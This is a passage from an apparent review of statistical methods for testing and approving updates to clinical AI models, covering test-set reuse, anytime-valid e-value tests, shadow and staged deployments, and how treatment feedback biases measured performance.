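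learning = S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_{V−1} | D_V)

potential = S(M_{V−1} | D_{V−1}) − S(M_{V−1} | D_V)

Learning is how much the update improves performance on current patients. Potential is how much worse the old version does on the new dataset than on the old one, so it measures how much performance there is to recover. The change a maker would report from the two separate tests equals learning minus potential.

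Suppose the old stroke model had 90% sensitivity on last year's scans and has 85% on this year's, while the new version has 89% on this year's. The reported change is a loss of one point, but learning is four points and potential is five. The hospital is better off with the update, even though the new version scores lower than the old one did last year. Conversely, an easier test set can make a useless update look like an improvement.

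The third measure, retention, is the new version's average performance on earlier datasets, with more weight on recent ones. With the decay rate that Burgon and colleagues use, retention for the third update puts 51% of the weight on the most recent of the earlier datasets and 19% on the original. This makes sense if the original patients no longer resemble current ones. If they still do, a serious loss of performance on the original dataset may barely change the average, so it would be safer to check each earlier dataset separately.

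The measures were tested on chest X-rays, with 300 test patients at each step and 25 repetitions. When the population shifted gradually, the model learned about as much as it needed to, and its performance stayed fairly stable. In a second experiment, only the last layer of the network was updated. Performance fell step by step while retention stayed stable, so the cause was a failure to adapt rather than forgetting. In a third experiment with faster shifts, the model scored highest when potential was lowest, which suggests that the test had become easier.

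These measures help a maker interpret a series, but they don't set a threshold for approval or control an error rate. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, offers a guarantee for changing populations. The method starts with several approval strategies, ranging from approving everything to approving nothing. As diagnoses arrive, it shifts weight toward the strategies that would have made the smallest errors. It can also abstain, which might mean sending the patient to a human expert, and each abstention carries a fixed penalty.

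The guarantee is that the average loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) won't exceed the cost of abstaining plus a margin. It requires that the population doesn't shift too far at once, and it gives up a good deal compared with the 2019 policies:

- It covers only the average over the whole period, so the model could do badly for months and make up for it later.
- It covers a single measure of loss. Sensitivity could fall while specificity rises, or one group of patients could lose while another gains.
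- It doesn't limit the number of bad approvals. The system may even use several versions at once, in a weighted blend that changes over time.

The limit can also be loose. In one of Feng's examples, abstaining counts as a loss of 0.15, and the average loss is guaranteed to be no more than 0.30, twice the loss from never making a prediction. In simulations with 75 new patients at each of 50 time points, the method did much better than this guarantee. A version with 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed policy in all four settings. Repeated t-tests did well when the population was stable but poorly when it shifted after each approval.

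Feng also tested the new method on ten years of intensive care records from Boston. The model predicted deaths, and a retrained version was proposed as an update every quarter. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075, slightly better than the roughly 0.08 from both the new method and repeated t-tests, but nobody could have known in advance that the updates would be good. The records also show less drift than there really was, because the hospital had randomly shifted patients' dates to protect their privacy.

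### Testing on the same cases again

Collecting data from new patients for every update is expensive, so developers have good reason to reuse a test set, but they may then tune later versions to its cases. Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018, *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*) found in simulations that this can happen even if developers see only one overall score and never the cases themselves. For instance, they may keep building on versions that scored higher only because of a few unusual scans.

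In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a model. The model appeared to be over 63% accurate on the test set.

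Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the test set. If a model scores about the same on the training and test data, the program reports only that the scores agree. If they differ, it gives the test score with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. In the same experiment, this prevented the false result. Gossmann and colleagues extended some of the theory to the AUC and found that Thresholdout greatly reduced overfitting in their simulations but made the scores slightly less certain.

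The difficulty is the size of the test set. Even with 10,000 test cases, Dwork and colleagues used less protective noise in their experiment than their proof requires. *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues, 2021) extended the work on the AUC. But *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) cites that paper among those whose methods need either prohibitively large test sets or very large amounts of noise. Four of the 2022 paper's six authors, including Gossmann, were at the FDA.

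Feng, Pennello and colleagues instead tell the developer only whether each update passed. Each sequence of passes and failures could lead to a different next update, so a series of T updates has 2^T − 1 possible tests, or about a million for 20 updates. The simplest correction divides the allowed error by that number. This can still be feasible because the number of cases needed grows slowly as the allowed error shrinks.

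The table applies this to 20 updates of the stroke model, with a five-point margin, 8% disagreement and 80% power. The last column assumes 2% prevalence and a network that scans 10,000 patients a month. The figures are rough because the bell-curve approximation is unreliable at such small error rates.

| Test data | Error allowed | Total confirmed positives | Months to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
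| New cases for every update | 2.5% per update | 5,040 | 25 |
| New cases for every update | 2.5% for the series | 9,600 | 48 |
| One set, all updates planned without seeing results | 2.5% for the series | 480 | 2.4 |
| One set, developer sees only pass or fail | 2.5% for the series | 1,270 | 6.4 |

Reusing one test set could therefore save almost 90% of the cases, even after a severe correction. The saving is greatest if the results do not influence later updates. For that case, *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives general formulas in which a new test set for each of T models requires T times as many cases in total as one shared set. The shared-set formula no longer holds once developers adapt to the results.

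A maker can also limit how much its developers learn from the test set by retiring it after a few failures. Dwork and colleagues describe a method of this kind. If the stroke model's maker retired the set after the third failed update, there would be 1,350 possible tests instead of a million, and about 790 confirmed positives would be enough.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues reduce the statistical power lost to the correction in other ways. When an update passes, they transfer its error allowance to later tests. They also account for the similarity between successive versions, since a version nearly identical to the last has little extra chance of passing by luck. In their most powerful method, the developer specifies in advance an exact recipe for hypothetical updates. The closer the actual updates stay to that recipe, the easier it is for good ones to pass.

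The first test of these methods simulated a developer who tried to exploit a test set of 100 cases. The original model was the best possible one, so all 50 proposed updates were worse. When each update was tested at a 10% error rate with no correction for repeated testing, the chance of approving at least one was 75%. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The corrected methods kept the chance of approving any bad update at or below 10%.

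Another simulation had a well-meaning developer, 800 test cases and 15 possible tests. The simplest correction approved an average of two updates, compared with 4.5 for transferring the allowance and 5.5 for the recipe method. The final AUC was 0.75 with the simplest correction and 0.80 with the recipe method. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive care records, using a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

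Reuse may do less harm in practice than in these simulations. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that new test sets for the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10 revealed little or no overfitting from years of reuse. Models generally scored lower on the new sets, but those that had been better on the old sets were still better. However, the ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes, while tests of medical devices often use a few hundred cases. That paper's title also suggests that having more classes reduces overfitting, and a stroke detector has only two.

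Keeping the scores secret is difficult because the FDA recommends that the labeling describe a device's performance after an update, and developers learn far more from a published sensitivity than from being told only that the update passed. The maker could measure the published figure on separate cases. Dwork and colleagues similarly suggest a separate dataset used only for accurate estimates.

A maker that compares several candidates before one release has a smaller version of the same problem. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) explains that testing each candidate at the full error rate and releasing any that passes breaks the guarantee. The maker can instead divide the error rate among the candidates, or test them in an order fixed in advance and stop at the first failure. If it repairs a failed candidate, it needs new data or a sequential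 plan written beforehand. These rules are stricter than the FDA's guidance, which sets no limit on repeat tests.

None of these corrections addresses the age of the cases. A test set collected prospectively for the first update is retrospective for every later one, so its patients and scanners may be outdated, as in any archive.

### Checking the results at any time

Prospective cases arrive gradually, and a maker will want to release a good update as soon as the evidence is sufficient, but an ordinary test doesn't allow this. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that p-values and confidence intervals planned for a fixed number of cases lose their guarantees if the analyst keeps checking and stops when the results look favorable. With five evenly spaced checks, for example, a 2.5% error rate grows to about 7%.

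Group-sequential tests avoid this if the maker plans the checks in advance. An anytime-valid test allows a check after every patient, with no fixed end. Many such tests use e-values, which work like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets repeatedly that the update is acceptable. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to make money if the update is unacceptable. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α, so a maker that allows a 2.5% chance of approving an unacceptable update can approve the update once the gambler has $40.

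For the stroke model, let X be +1 if only the new version detects a confirmed positive, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if they agree. With a five-point margin, each case could multiply the winnings by

1 + λ × (X + 0.05) / 1.05

where λ is the size of the bet. At λ = 0.5, a stroke that only the new version catches multiplies the money by 1.5, one that only the old version catches multiplies it by about 0.55, and agreement multiplies it by 1.024. If the update has lost exactly five points of sensitivity, these changes average out to nothing.

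If the two versions are equally good and disagree on 8% of positives, the winnings reach $40 after about 270 confirmed positives on average. That average is close to the 252 in the ordinary test, but roughly one test in ten would need more than 500. The main advantage is that a maker can continue an inconclusive test without starting over. The maker can also stop early if the new version is clearly better.

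*Evidence-Gated Research* (2026) uses bets of this form to decide which candidate models to adopt, and averages over several bet sizes so nobody has to guess the best one. It also warns that each bet must be fair given everything that came before. If scans from the same hospital tend to give similar results, the maker may have to bet on whole groups of scans, and would then need more scans.

Some recent work uses anytime-valid tests to check, without any diagnoses, which cases an update affects. A maker might declare, for example, that an update affects only scans from one new type of scanner. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes a test of such a declaration, which counts how often outputs change on other scans. If none do, one version of the test can certify after 172 cases, at a 5% error rate, that the update changes the outputs for no more than 2% of those scans. No valid method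 could do this with fewer than 149 cases, almost exactly the number the rule of three gives. Any hospital could run this check in days. But if only 2% of patients have a blocked artery, changes to 2% of the scans could include every stroke, so the maker would still need some confirmed positives.

Makers using e-values still need to limit errors over a series of updates. If a maker runs 20 anytime-valid tests at 2.5% each, the chance of at least one bad approval can still reach 40%. *Where Did the Update Go?* splits the allowed error equally among four candidates for one update. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) notes that e-values also suit procedures in which new hypotheses keep arriving, so a maker could combine e-values with an error budget like the one in the 2019 approval policies.

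*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) goes further and describes a method that limits the chance of *ever* approving an invalid version, even in an endless series. It suggests that the method could serve as a framework for evaluating updates under PCCPs. However, the AI systems in that study perform statistical analyses, and the method checks them on simulated data, which a computer can produce in any quantity. Nobody can simulate stroke patients realistically enough to replace real ones, so the supply of confirmed cases would still limit how many updates the maker of a clinical model could verify.

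Real-world data can also violate the assumptions behind these tests. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) examined anytime-valid methods on real streams of forecasts. One family of detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried, and the automatic responses to alarms did more harm than good. The paper recommends first running the complete system on clean data and reporting how often it raises an alarm. A maker could test an approval policy in a similar way by submitting the current version as if it were an update, along with deliberately worsened copies, and counting how many of those copies pass.

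## When prospective data are needed, and what can replace them

A maker can export the confirmed positives for a test from an archive in perhaps a few days, or wait months for new ones. Those who favor waiting point out, correctly for some archives, that archived cases may not resemble current patients, may have been used to tune the update, and can't show how it behaves in live systems. Each of these problems has a partial remedy that is less demanding than a full prospective test.

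### Old cases and current patients

Archived data can easily be too old to replace prospective data. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied a Google system that reads mammograms. They set its threshold using scans from 2016, then ran it silently in the winter of 2023–24 at 12 London sites belonging to two screening services. At one service, the AI flagged 11.3% of women for more tests, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new scans, so the model still ranked patients well, but the old threshold no longer suited the new scans.

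Newer equipment was probably one cause. In the archived part of the study, the AI flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer.

However, the problem was the age of the scans, not the use of archived data. Scans from the same sites in autumn 2023 would probably have shown the high recall rate within days, because counting recalls requires no diagnoses.

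Another weakness of new cases is their short follow-up. With 39 months of follow-up, the AI had detected 54.1% of cancers and the first reader 43.7%. When the researchers counted only cancers found at the original screening, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. The AI had also flagged 25% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. In a test on new patients, those correct warnings would have counted as false alarms. To find out whether an update detects cancers earlier, a maker may need scans that are a few years old.

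### Cases the maker has already seen

If a hospital tests an update on prospective cases and stores the exact software file before the first patient arrives, it doesn't have to trust the maker's account of who saw which cases.

A sequestered archive offers nearly the same protection as prospective data. A hospital that has never shared data with the maker could take every eligible scan from the past three months, have its own specialists read them, and run the updated model on the scans itself. Using every eligible scan prevents the maker from picking easy cases. Prospective cases need the same precautions, and they lose their advantage once the maker has seen the results and starts work on the next version.

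### Faults that appear only in live use

Evidence for the third argument comes from *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), which tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. The model's AUC was 0.90 on archived images but 0.50, no better than guessing, on new patients. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main problem was that the archived images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85.

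De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that a timeout in an old computer system in Aberdeen kept the images of 29% of women from reaching a mammography AI. A test on exported scans would not have revealed this failure.

These faults justify a live test, but it may not need to be long. The kidney model flagged every kidney in its first silent trial, although its specificity on archived images had been 69%. If that specificity had held, the chance of ten false alarms in ten unrelated infants who didn't need surgery would have been about one in 120,000, so a handful of patients could have exposed the problem. An update usually keeps the old version's working connection, so the risk is greatest when the update changes how the software receives or prepares its inputs.

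### The cost of waiting

While a maker tests a good update, patients keep getting the worse version. Suppose an update would raise the stroke model's sensitivity by two points. During a six-month test in the network with 500 stroke patients a year, the old version would miss about five strokes that the new one would have caught. If the update lowered sensitivity by five points, releasing it without the test would cause 12 or 13 additional misses over the same period.

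With these invented figures, immediate release would miss fewer strokes overall if fewer than about 29% of updates were bad. Few makers know what share of their updates are bad, and most would rightly hesitate to rely on a guess. But they have options between a six-month test and no test. A recent, sequestered archive can catch most bad updates within weeks, and a short live run can catch technical faults. A long prospective test before release therefore makes most sense when no suitable archive exists.

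Slow approval also has drawbacks. The vendor of the Aberdeen system recommended recalibrating it before the study, but de Vries and colleagues lacked the time and the governance approvals to do so. They used older thresholds instead, and at one of them the AI flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. Some of that increase could be due to chance.

### What each kind of change needs

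A **bug fix** should change only the outputs that the bug affected. The maker can run both versions on recent scans to confirm that the other outputs stay the same, which doesn't require diagnoses. Specialists then check the cases whose outputs changed. If the fix alters most outputs, as converting the kidney images did, the updated model needs the same test as a retrained one. Kwong and colleagues retrained their model after that fix and ran a second silent trial on 202 infants, in which the AUC was 0.91.

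A **new threshold** doesn't change the model's scores, so the maker can calculate its sensitivity and specificity from stored scores if it knows the diagnoses. The cases should come from the hospitals and scanners where the threshold will apply. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that separate thresholds for three types of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

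Setting a threshold from alert rates alone is faster but less reliable. After about two weeks, Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold, aiming for the AI to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. One service just met the target (6.7% against the reader's 4.7%), while the other missed it (10% against 4.7%). A recall rate also doesn't measure how many cancers the new threshold misses.

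**Recalibration** converts the scores to new values, often using a formula with only one or two adjustable numbers. Feng and colleagues' 2022 paper on quality improvement notes that such simple updates are often highly effective because medical data accumulate slowly and complex updates can fit noise. Recent archived cases from the hospital are usually enough, if the maker uses some to fit the recalibration and others to test it. The test should cover both calibration and sensitivity at the threshold in use.

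**Retraining on more data** can change any output, so it calls for the full paired test. Recent sequestered cases seem reasonable for this, followed by a short shadow deployment. The maker should also test functions that it didn't mean to change. *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*, by the radiology journalist Carey, describes an AI tool that University Hospitals in Cleveland uses to measure calcium in the coronary arteries on CT scans. Version 1.4 was trained on more data and was supposed to find stents better. It found eight of ten, while version 1.3 had found none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5, and 18 patients moved from moderate to minimal calcium.

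Carey explains in *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates* that the hospital found the problem by running both versions on 110 consecutive existing scans. A lower score isn't necessarily wrong, but the older version did better in 58% of cases. A small retrospective check was enough to find the problem because the hospital used its own patients' scans.

For a **new scanner or input**, the need for prospective data depends on whether anyone already has the cases. Other hospitals' archives may supply them if those hospitals have used the scanner for a year, but if the scanner is new to the market, its maker has to collect cases prospectively. Even a large archive may contain few cases from a newer scanner. Only 4,692 of the 115,973 women in Kelly and colleagues' archive had scans from the newer machine. At the study's overall cancer rate, that is about 80 cancers, enough for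 a margin of about nine points at 8% disagreement. For new inputs such as blood tests, an archive may also include results that arrived after the model would have had to give its answer. A live run can check whether the results arrive in time.

The case for prospective data is strongest when an update extends a model to a **wider population**. Archives often contain a reliable diagnosis only for patients whose doctors ordered the right test, whereas a prospective plan can require that test for everyone. Kelly and colleagues estimate that each subgroup needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, for a confidence interval of plus or minus five points. That is a little low for a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin, because with an interval that wide, a model as good as its comparator would pass only about half the time.

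### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, or silent trial, a hospital runs the new version on live patient data while staff keep using the old one. Both versions process the same scans, which gives the maker a paired comparison. The hospital also learns how many alerts to expect, how long they take and which inputs go missing. It doesn't learn how staff would respond to the new alerts or whether patients would do better. The old version also still influences treatment, which can bias the comparison.

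The London study was a shadow deployment, although it compared the AI with human readers rather than with an older version. In 9,266 women, it showed that the system worked technically, typically producing a result within 18 minutes of the scan, and that the threshold was wrong. But screening found cancer in only 73 of the women. With so few positives and 8% disagreement, a paired test of an update could support a margin no tighter than 9.3 points. Kelly and colleagues likewise found two months of data too little for conclusions about fairness.

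A silent model may also detect disease that staff have missed, and withholding that result is hard to justify. In Aberdeen, two people read each mammogram as usual, and the AI's result stayed hidden unless it had flagged a woman they had cleared. A second look at these cases found 11 more cancers. This is a sensible compromise, although it meant the study was not entirely silent.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for these trials. The CANAIRI project is writing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

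### Staged release

In a staged release, the maker gives the update to a few hospitals first and keeps the ability to restore the old version. This shows how staff use the new version and limits the damage if it is worse. Suppose all the maker's customers together treat 10,000 people with blocked arteries a year, and the first hospitals treat 5% of them. Over six months, a five-percentage-point loss of sensitivity would cause 12 or 13 additional missed alerts at those hospitals, compared with about 250 if all customers had received the update at once.

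The results can be hard to interpret because hospitals differ and care changes over time. A stepped-wedge trial addresses much of this by switching hospitals to the new system one after another, in random order. The design also suits software that can't be deployed everywhere at once, which is why researchers at the University of Wisconsin chose it for an AI note-taking tool, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*.

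Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, describe a stepped-wedge trial of a stroke alert at four hospitals. Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the procedure began 11 minutes sooner with the alert and its messaging system. The trial didn't establish whether patients recovered better. It tested introducing AI, and updating it would probably change the time by much less. A staged release at only a few hospitals is unlikely to detect small differences or rare failures.

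Before releasing an update, the maker has to prepare a way to restore the old version. In Cleveland, the vendor installed the calcium-scoring update systemwide under the FDA's framework for change plans. The radiologists preferred the old version but couldn't automatically return to it, and Carey reports that they were still working with the vendor on what to do. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends setting in advance the rollback procedures and the limits for suspending a system.

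### Randomized comparison

A computer can also randomly assign patients to the old or the new version. Technology companies run tens of thousands of these experiments a year, called A/B tests, according to *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research*. Only random assignment gives strong evidence that an update itself changed treatment or outcomes. If the same doctors would see both versions, it may be better to randomize by hospital or by week, though this usually takes more patients.

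Published trials generally compare AI with no AI. Trials that randomize patients between two versions of one clinical model seem to be very rare, if any exist. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomized 1,356 people in Taiwan to colonoscopy with or without AI. Colonoscopy with AI was non-inferior in the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. A significant increase appeared only in an exploratory subgroup and came from very small growths.

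Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening was much larger. De Vries and colleagues report that its safety analysis of 80,033 women found one more cancer per 1,000 with AI and 44% less reading work. Results published in January 2026 showed higher sensitivity with AI and 98.5% specificity in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

Comparing two versions on patient outcomes would take far more people. Suppose a correct stroke alert raises a patient's chance of living independently from 40% to 50%, and an update catches two more strokes in every 100. The update would then raise the share of stroke patients who live independently by only 0.2 percentage points. A trial would need nearly a million stroke patients in each group to have 80% power to detect this difference.

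The trial could randomize only patients on whom the versions disagree, because the others would get the same alerts in either group. At 8% disagreement, it would then need about 155,000 stroke patients in total, which is still far too many for a routine update. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional randomized trials are poorly suited to evolving algorithms because such trials are slow and static. A randomized comparison seems worthwhile mainly when an update is likely to change treatment substantially.

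### Needing fewer expert labels

Whichever design a maker uses, specialists can read fewer scans by concentrating on those where the versions disagree, because only disagreements affect the comparison. If the versions disagree on 4% of the 12,600 scans in the five-point test at 2% prevalence, specialists would have about 500 to read. The Aberdeen study did something similar with AI and human readers. Only 1,345 of the 10,889 women (12%) needed the additional review, and 63% of those reviews took no more than 30 seconds.

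This works if an alert is the only output that matters and the reviewers don't know which version raised it. It doesn't count strokes that both versions missed, so it can't give either version's sensitivity. The maker also needs an estimate of the total number of strokes to express the difference in percentage points. Specialists can produce that estimate by reading a random sample of the scans on which the versions agree, plus extra scans that both flagged.

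Another method, prediction-powered inference, combines a few expert labels with many machine labels. Suppose a language model reads the records of 10,000 patients and labels 2.6% of them as having had a blocked artery. Specialists check a random sample of 500 other patients from the same hospitals and find ten (2.0%), but the language model labels 12 of them (2.4%). It has overcounted by 0.4 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 2.2%. The general formula is

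estimate = λ × M + D

where M is the average machine label among the unchecked patients, and D is the average of (expert label − λ × machine label) among the checked ones. The example uses λ = 1, and λ = 0 ignores the machine labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased. By contrast, treating machine labels as true produces too many false positive findings, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns.

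The main assumption is that the checked patients represent the unchecked ones. If specialists check records from only one hospital, the correction may be wrong for the others. With the best λ and a very large number of unchecked patients, the number of expert labels the maker needs falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between machine and expert labels. If the maker would otherwise need 500 expert labels, it needs 180 when r is 0.8 and 455 when r is 0.3.

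Building a good machine judge may itself require some work from experts. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that leading language models, given only published grading rules, disagreed with one another and with physicians about the quality of clinical answers. The researchers improved a smaller model's judgments using just 93 physician-scored responses from two cases.

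Rare diseases limit the benefit, because a random sample of 500 patients at 2% prevalence contains only about ten positives. Specialists can check more of the likely positives if the maker weights the results to correct for the oversampling. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) presents a method for choosing which cases to label, with a test on chest X-rays.

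A maker can also borrow data from tests of earlier versions. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose this for trials in which an AI selects high-risk patients, who then receive either an intervention or usual care at random. (They call the design BRIDGE, but it is unrelated to Sunaryono's method of the same name.) If an earlier trial already included patients whom the new version would also select, their results can replace some of the new enrollment. When both trials would be the same size and the overlap is the same in both directions, the number of new patients is

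N × (1 − overlap)

where N is the enrollment without reuse. Nercessian and colleagues ran two successive breast cancer models on 130,712 mammograms. Of the 5% that the newer model ranked as highest risk, 46.6% were also in the older model's top 5%. They then simulated a trial that offers MRI scans to high-risk women, assuming that 2% would develop cancer and that MRI would reduce the relevant cancers by 30%. Without reuse, the trial needed 20,392 women. With reuse, it needed 9,503 fewer and saved $2.85 million in MRI costs. The overlap with a model trained to assess breast density, rather than cancer risk, was only 2.5%, so reuse would have saved almost nothing.

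The method assumes that women selected by both models would have the same outcomes today as in the earlier trial. This assumption fails if, for example, more high-risk women now take tamoxifen to prevent cancer, as Nercessian and colleagues point out. Borrowing the earlier results therefore brings back the original problem with old cases. Their checklist includes confirming that the patients, outcome measures and treatment are still comparable, and that clinicians follow the AI's recommendations as closely as before. A maker could also enroll a few hundred women selected by both models, which would reveal a large change in cancer rates but probably not a small one.

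## When treatment changes the outcomes used for testing

Some clinical models predict an event that staff can still prevent. For example, a hospital may use a model to warn that a ward patient is about to deteriorate and need intensive care. If the warning is right and treatment works, the records show an alert with no event after it. Anyone who later tests the model on those records will count the alert as a false alarm.

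A larger test makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias, because the additional cases are biased in the same way.

### An equal model that looks better

Suppose 100 patients on the wards would deteriorate without treatment. The live model flags 80 of them, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Staff treat those 80, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of them. That leaves 60 patients who deteriorate, 40 of whom the model flagged, so its measured sensitivity is 67%.

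Meanwhile, the maker runs a candidate update in shadow deployment. The candidate also flags 80 of the 100 patients: 60 that the live model flagged and all 20 that it missed. If treatment works equally well whether or not the candidate flagged the patient, 30 of the 60 still deteriorate, as do all 20 untreated patients. The candidate appears to have caught 50 of 60 events, or 83%, which is 17 points higher than the live model's apparent rate even though the candidate is no better.

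| | Without treatment | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Live model flags | 80 (80%) | 40 (67%) |
| Candidate flags | 80 (80%) | 50 (83%) |
| Only the live model flags | 20 | 10 |
| Only the candidate flags | 20 | 20 |

This happens because a paired test compares the events that only one version caught, and treatment has removed half of those that only the live model caught but none of those that only the candidate caught, as the last two rows show.

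A much worse candidate could pass the same test. Suppose it flags only 40 of the live model's 80 patients, plus the 20 that the live model missed. Its true sensitivity is 60%, but in the records it catches 40 of 60 events, as many as the live model. With about 2,100 recorded events, it would have an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin, and more events would raise that chance.

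If the maker releases the first candidate, staff begin to act on its alerts, and its measured sensitivity drops from 83% to 67%, which would make the release look like a failure. If the maker kept the old version running silently, that version would now appear to have a sensitivity of 83%.

Treatment also changes the recorded positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients, and the live model also flags 90 of the 900 who would have stayed stable. Its true positive predictive value is 80 out of 170 (47%), but the records show 40 out of 170 (24%). Its negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who stay well, is still recorded correctly at 98%, because the live model's alerts didn't change how staff treated those patients. The candidate's recorded negative predictive value is too high, because some patients it didn't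 flag stayed well only because the live model flagged them and staff treated them.

### Retraining on treated patients

The same records can distort retraining. Suppose patients with low blood pressure and a fast pulse have a 40% risk of deteriorating, and the model alerts staff when the predicted risk is at least 30%. Staff treat all of these patients and halve the risk, so only 20% deteriorate in the new records. A model retrained on those records predicts a 20% risk for such patients and stops flagging them. If staff then stop treating them, the risk returns to 40%, and the model starts flagging them again after the next retraining.

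Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyzed this cycle mathematically. They assumed that each version perfectly fits the data collected while its predecessor was in use. For a given type of patient, the estimated risk then follows

new estimate = h(old estimate)

where h gives the risk that remains after staff have responded to the old estimate. Higher estimates prompt more treatment and leave less risk, so successive estimates alternate above and below a balance point. If staff respond strongly enough, the estimates never settle and end up switching between two values.

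If doctors respond less strongly to the score, successive estimates can converge. Suppose the risk is 40% without treatment and 0.4 × (1 − estimate) with it. The estimates run 40%, 24%, 30%, 28% and settle near 29%. The model then correctly predicts the risk under the treatment its score prompts. But a new doctor might mistake 29% for the risk without treatment.

Liley and colleagues also proved that a better method of fitting a model can worsen its measured performance, so a hospital might reject a real improvement. For this reason, they called the FDA's 2019 proposal for updates potentially "seriously flawed". That criticism seems fair for models that predict preventable events, but the problem is much smaller for models that read images, as many authorized devices do. Liley and colleagues also assume in their proof that developers use only the latest data and ignore treatment, which a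 careful developer wouldn't do.

### Simulations on hospital records

Researchers have simulated these effects by changing the outcomes in real patient records. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), an early study, looked at the opposite error, in which a false alarm leads to the outcome it predicted. In its example, a model wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die. The doctor believes the prediction and switches to palliative care, the patient dies, and the prediction looks correct in the records.

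The researchers used 31,269 cases from a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients died, and relabeled false alarms as deaths before each retraining. When doctors always trusted the model, its false-alarm rate on test cases that had not been relabeled kept rising from the initial 20%, even though the researchers reset the threshold after every update to hold the recorded rate at 20%. The AUC of a logistic regression model stayed stable. In a separate comparison, a model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did better than one retrained every year on the altered records. When the records were not altered, yearly retraining was clearly better.

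Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, divided intensive care records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death in one period. They then simulated its use in the next period, changing some correctly predicted deaths to survivals to represent successful treatment. When they changed 5%, a single retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set for 90% sensitivity, specificity fell from 44% to 27%.

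Specificity fell surprisingly far for so few changed outcomes. Averaged over all the retrainings, it was 60% with no changes, 48% when using the model prevented 5% of the deaths it predicted, and 41% when using it prevented half. Preventing ten times as many deaths lowered specificity by only seven more points, so something else probably contributed to the first drop. It may be neglect of unflagged patients, which the researchers simulated by changing up to 1% of the correctly unflagged survivors to deaths.

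Vaid and colleagues also found that using one model can distort the data used to train another. In records from Mount Sinai in New York, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed soon after a kidney injury. If a kidney model had prevented half of the injuries it predicted, 185 of those deaths would have disappeared from the records used to train a later mortality model. The mortality model's AUC would have fallen only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity would have fallen from 63% to 54%. A maker that checks only how hospitals use its own product could miss this effect.

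*Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) reports a simulation based on a published model that predicts deterioration from health records. The simulation varied the probability that an alert leads to treatment for a previously untreated patient and the probability that the treatment prevents the event. As both approached 100%, the measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's predictions had not changed. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) present the same simulation in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*.

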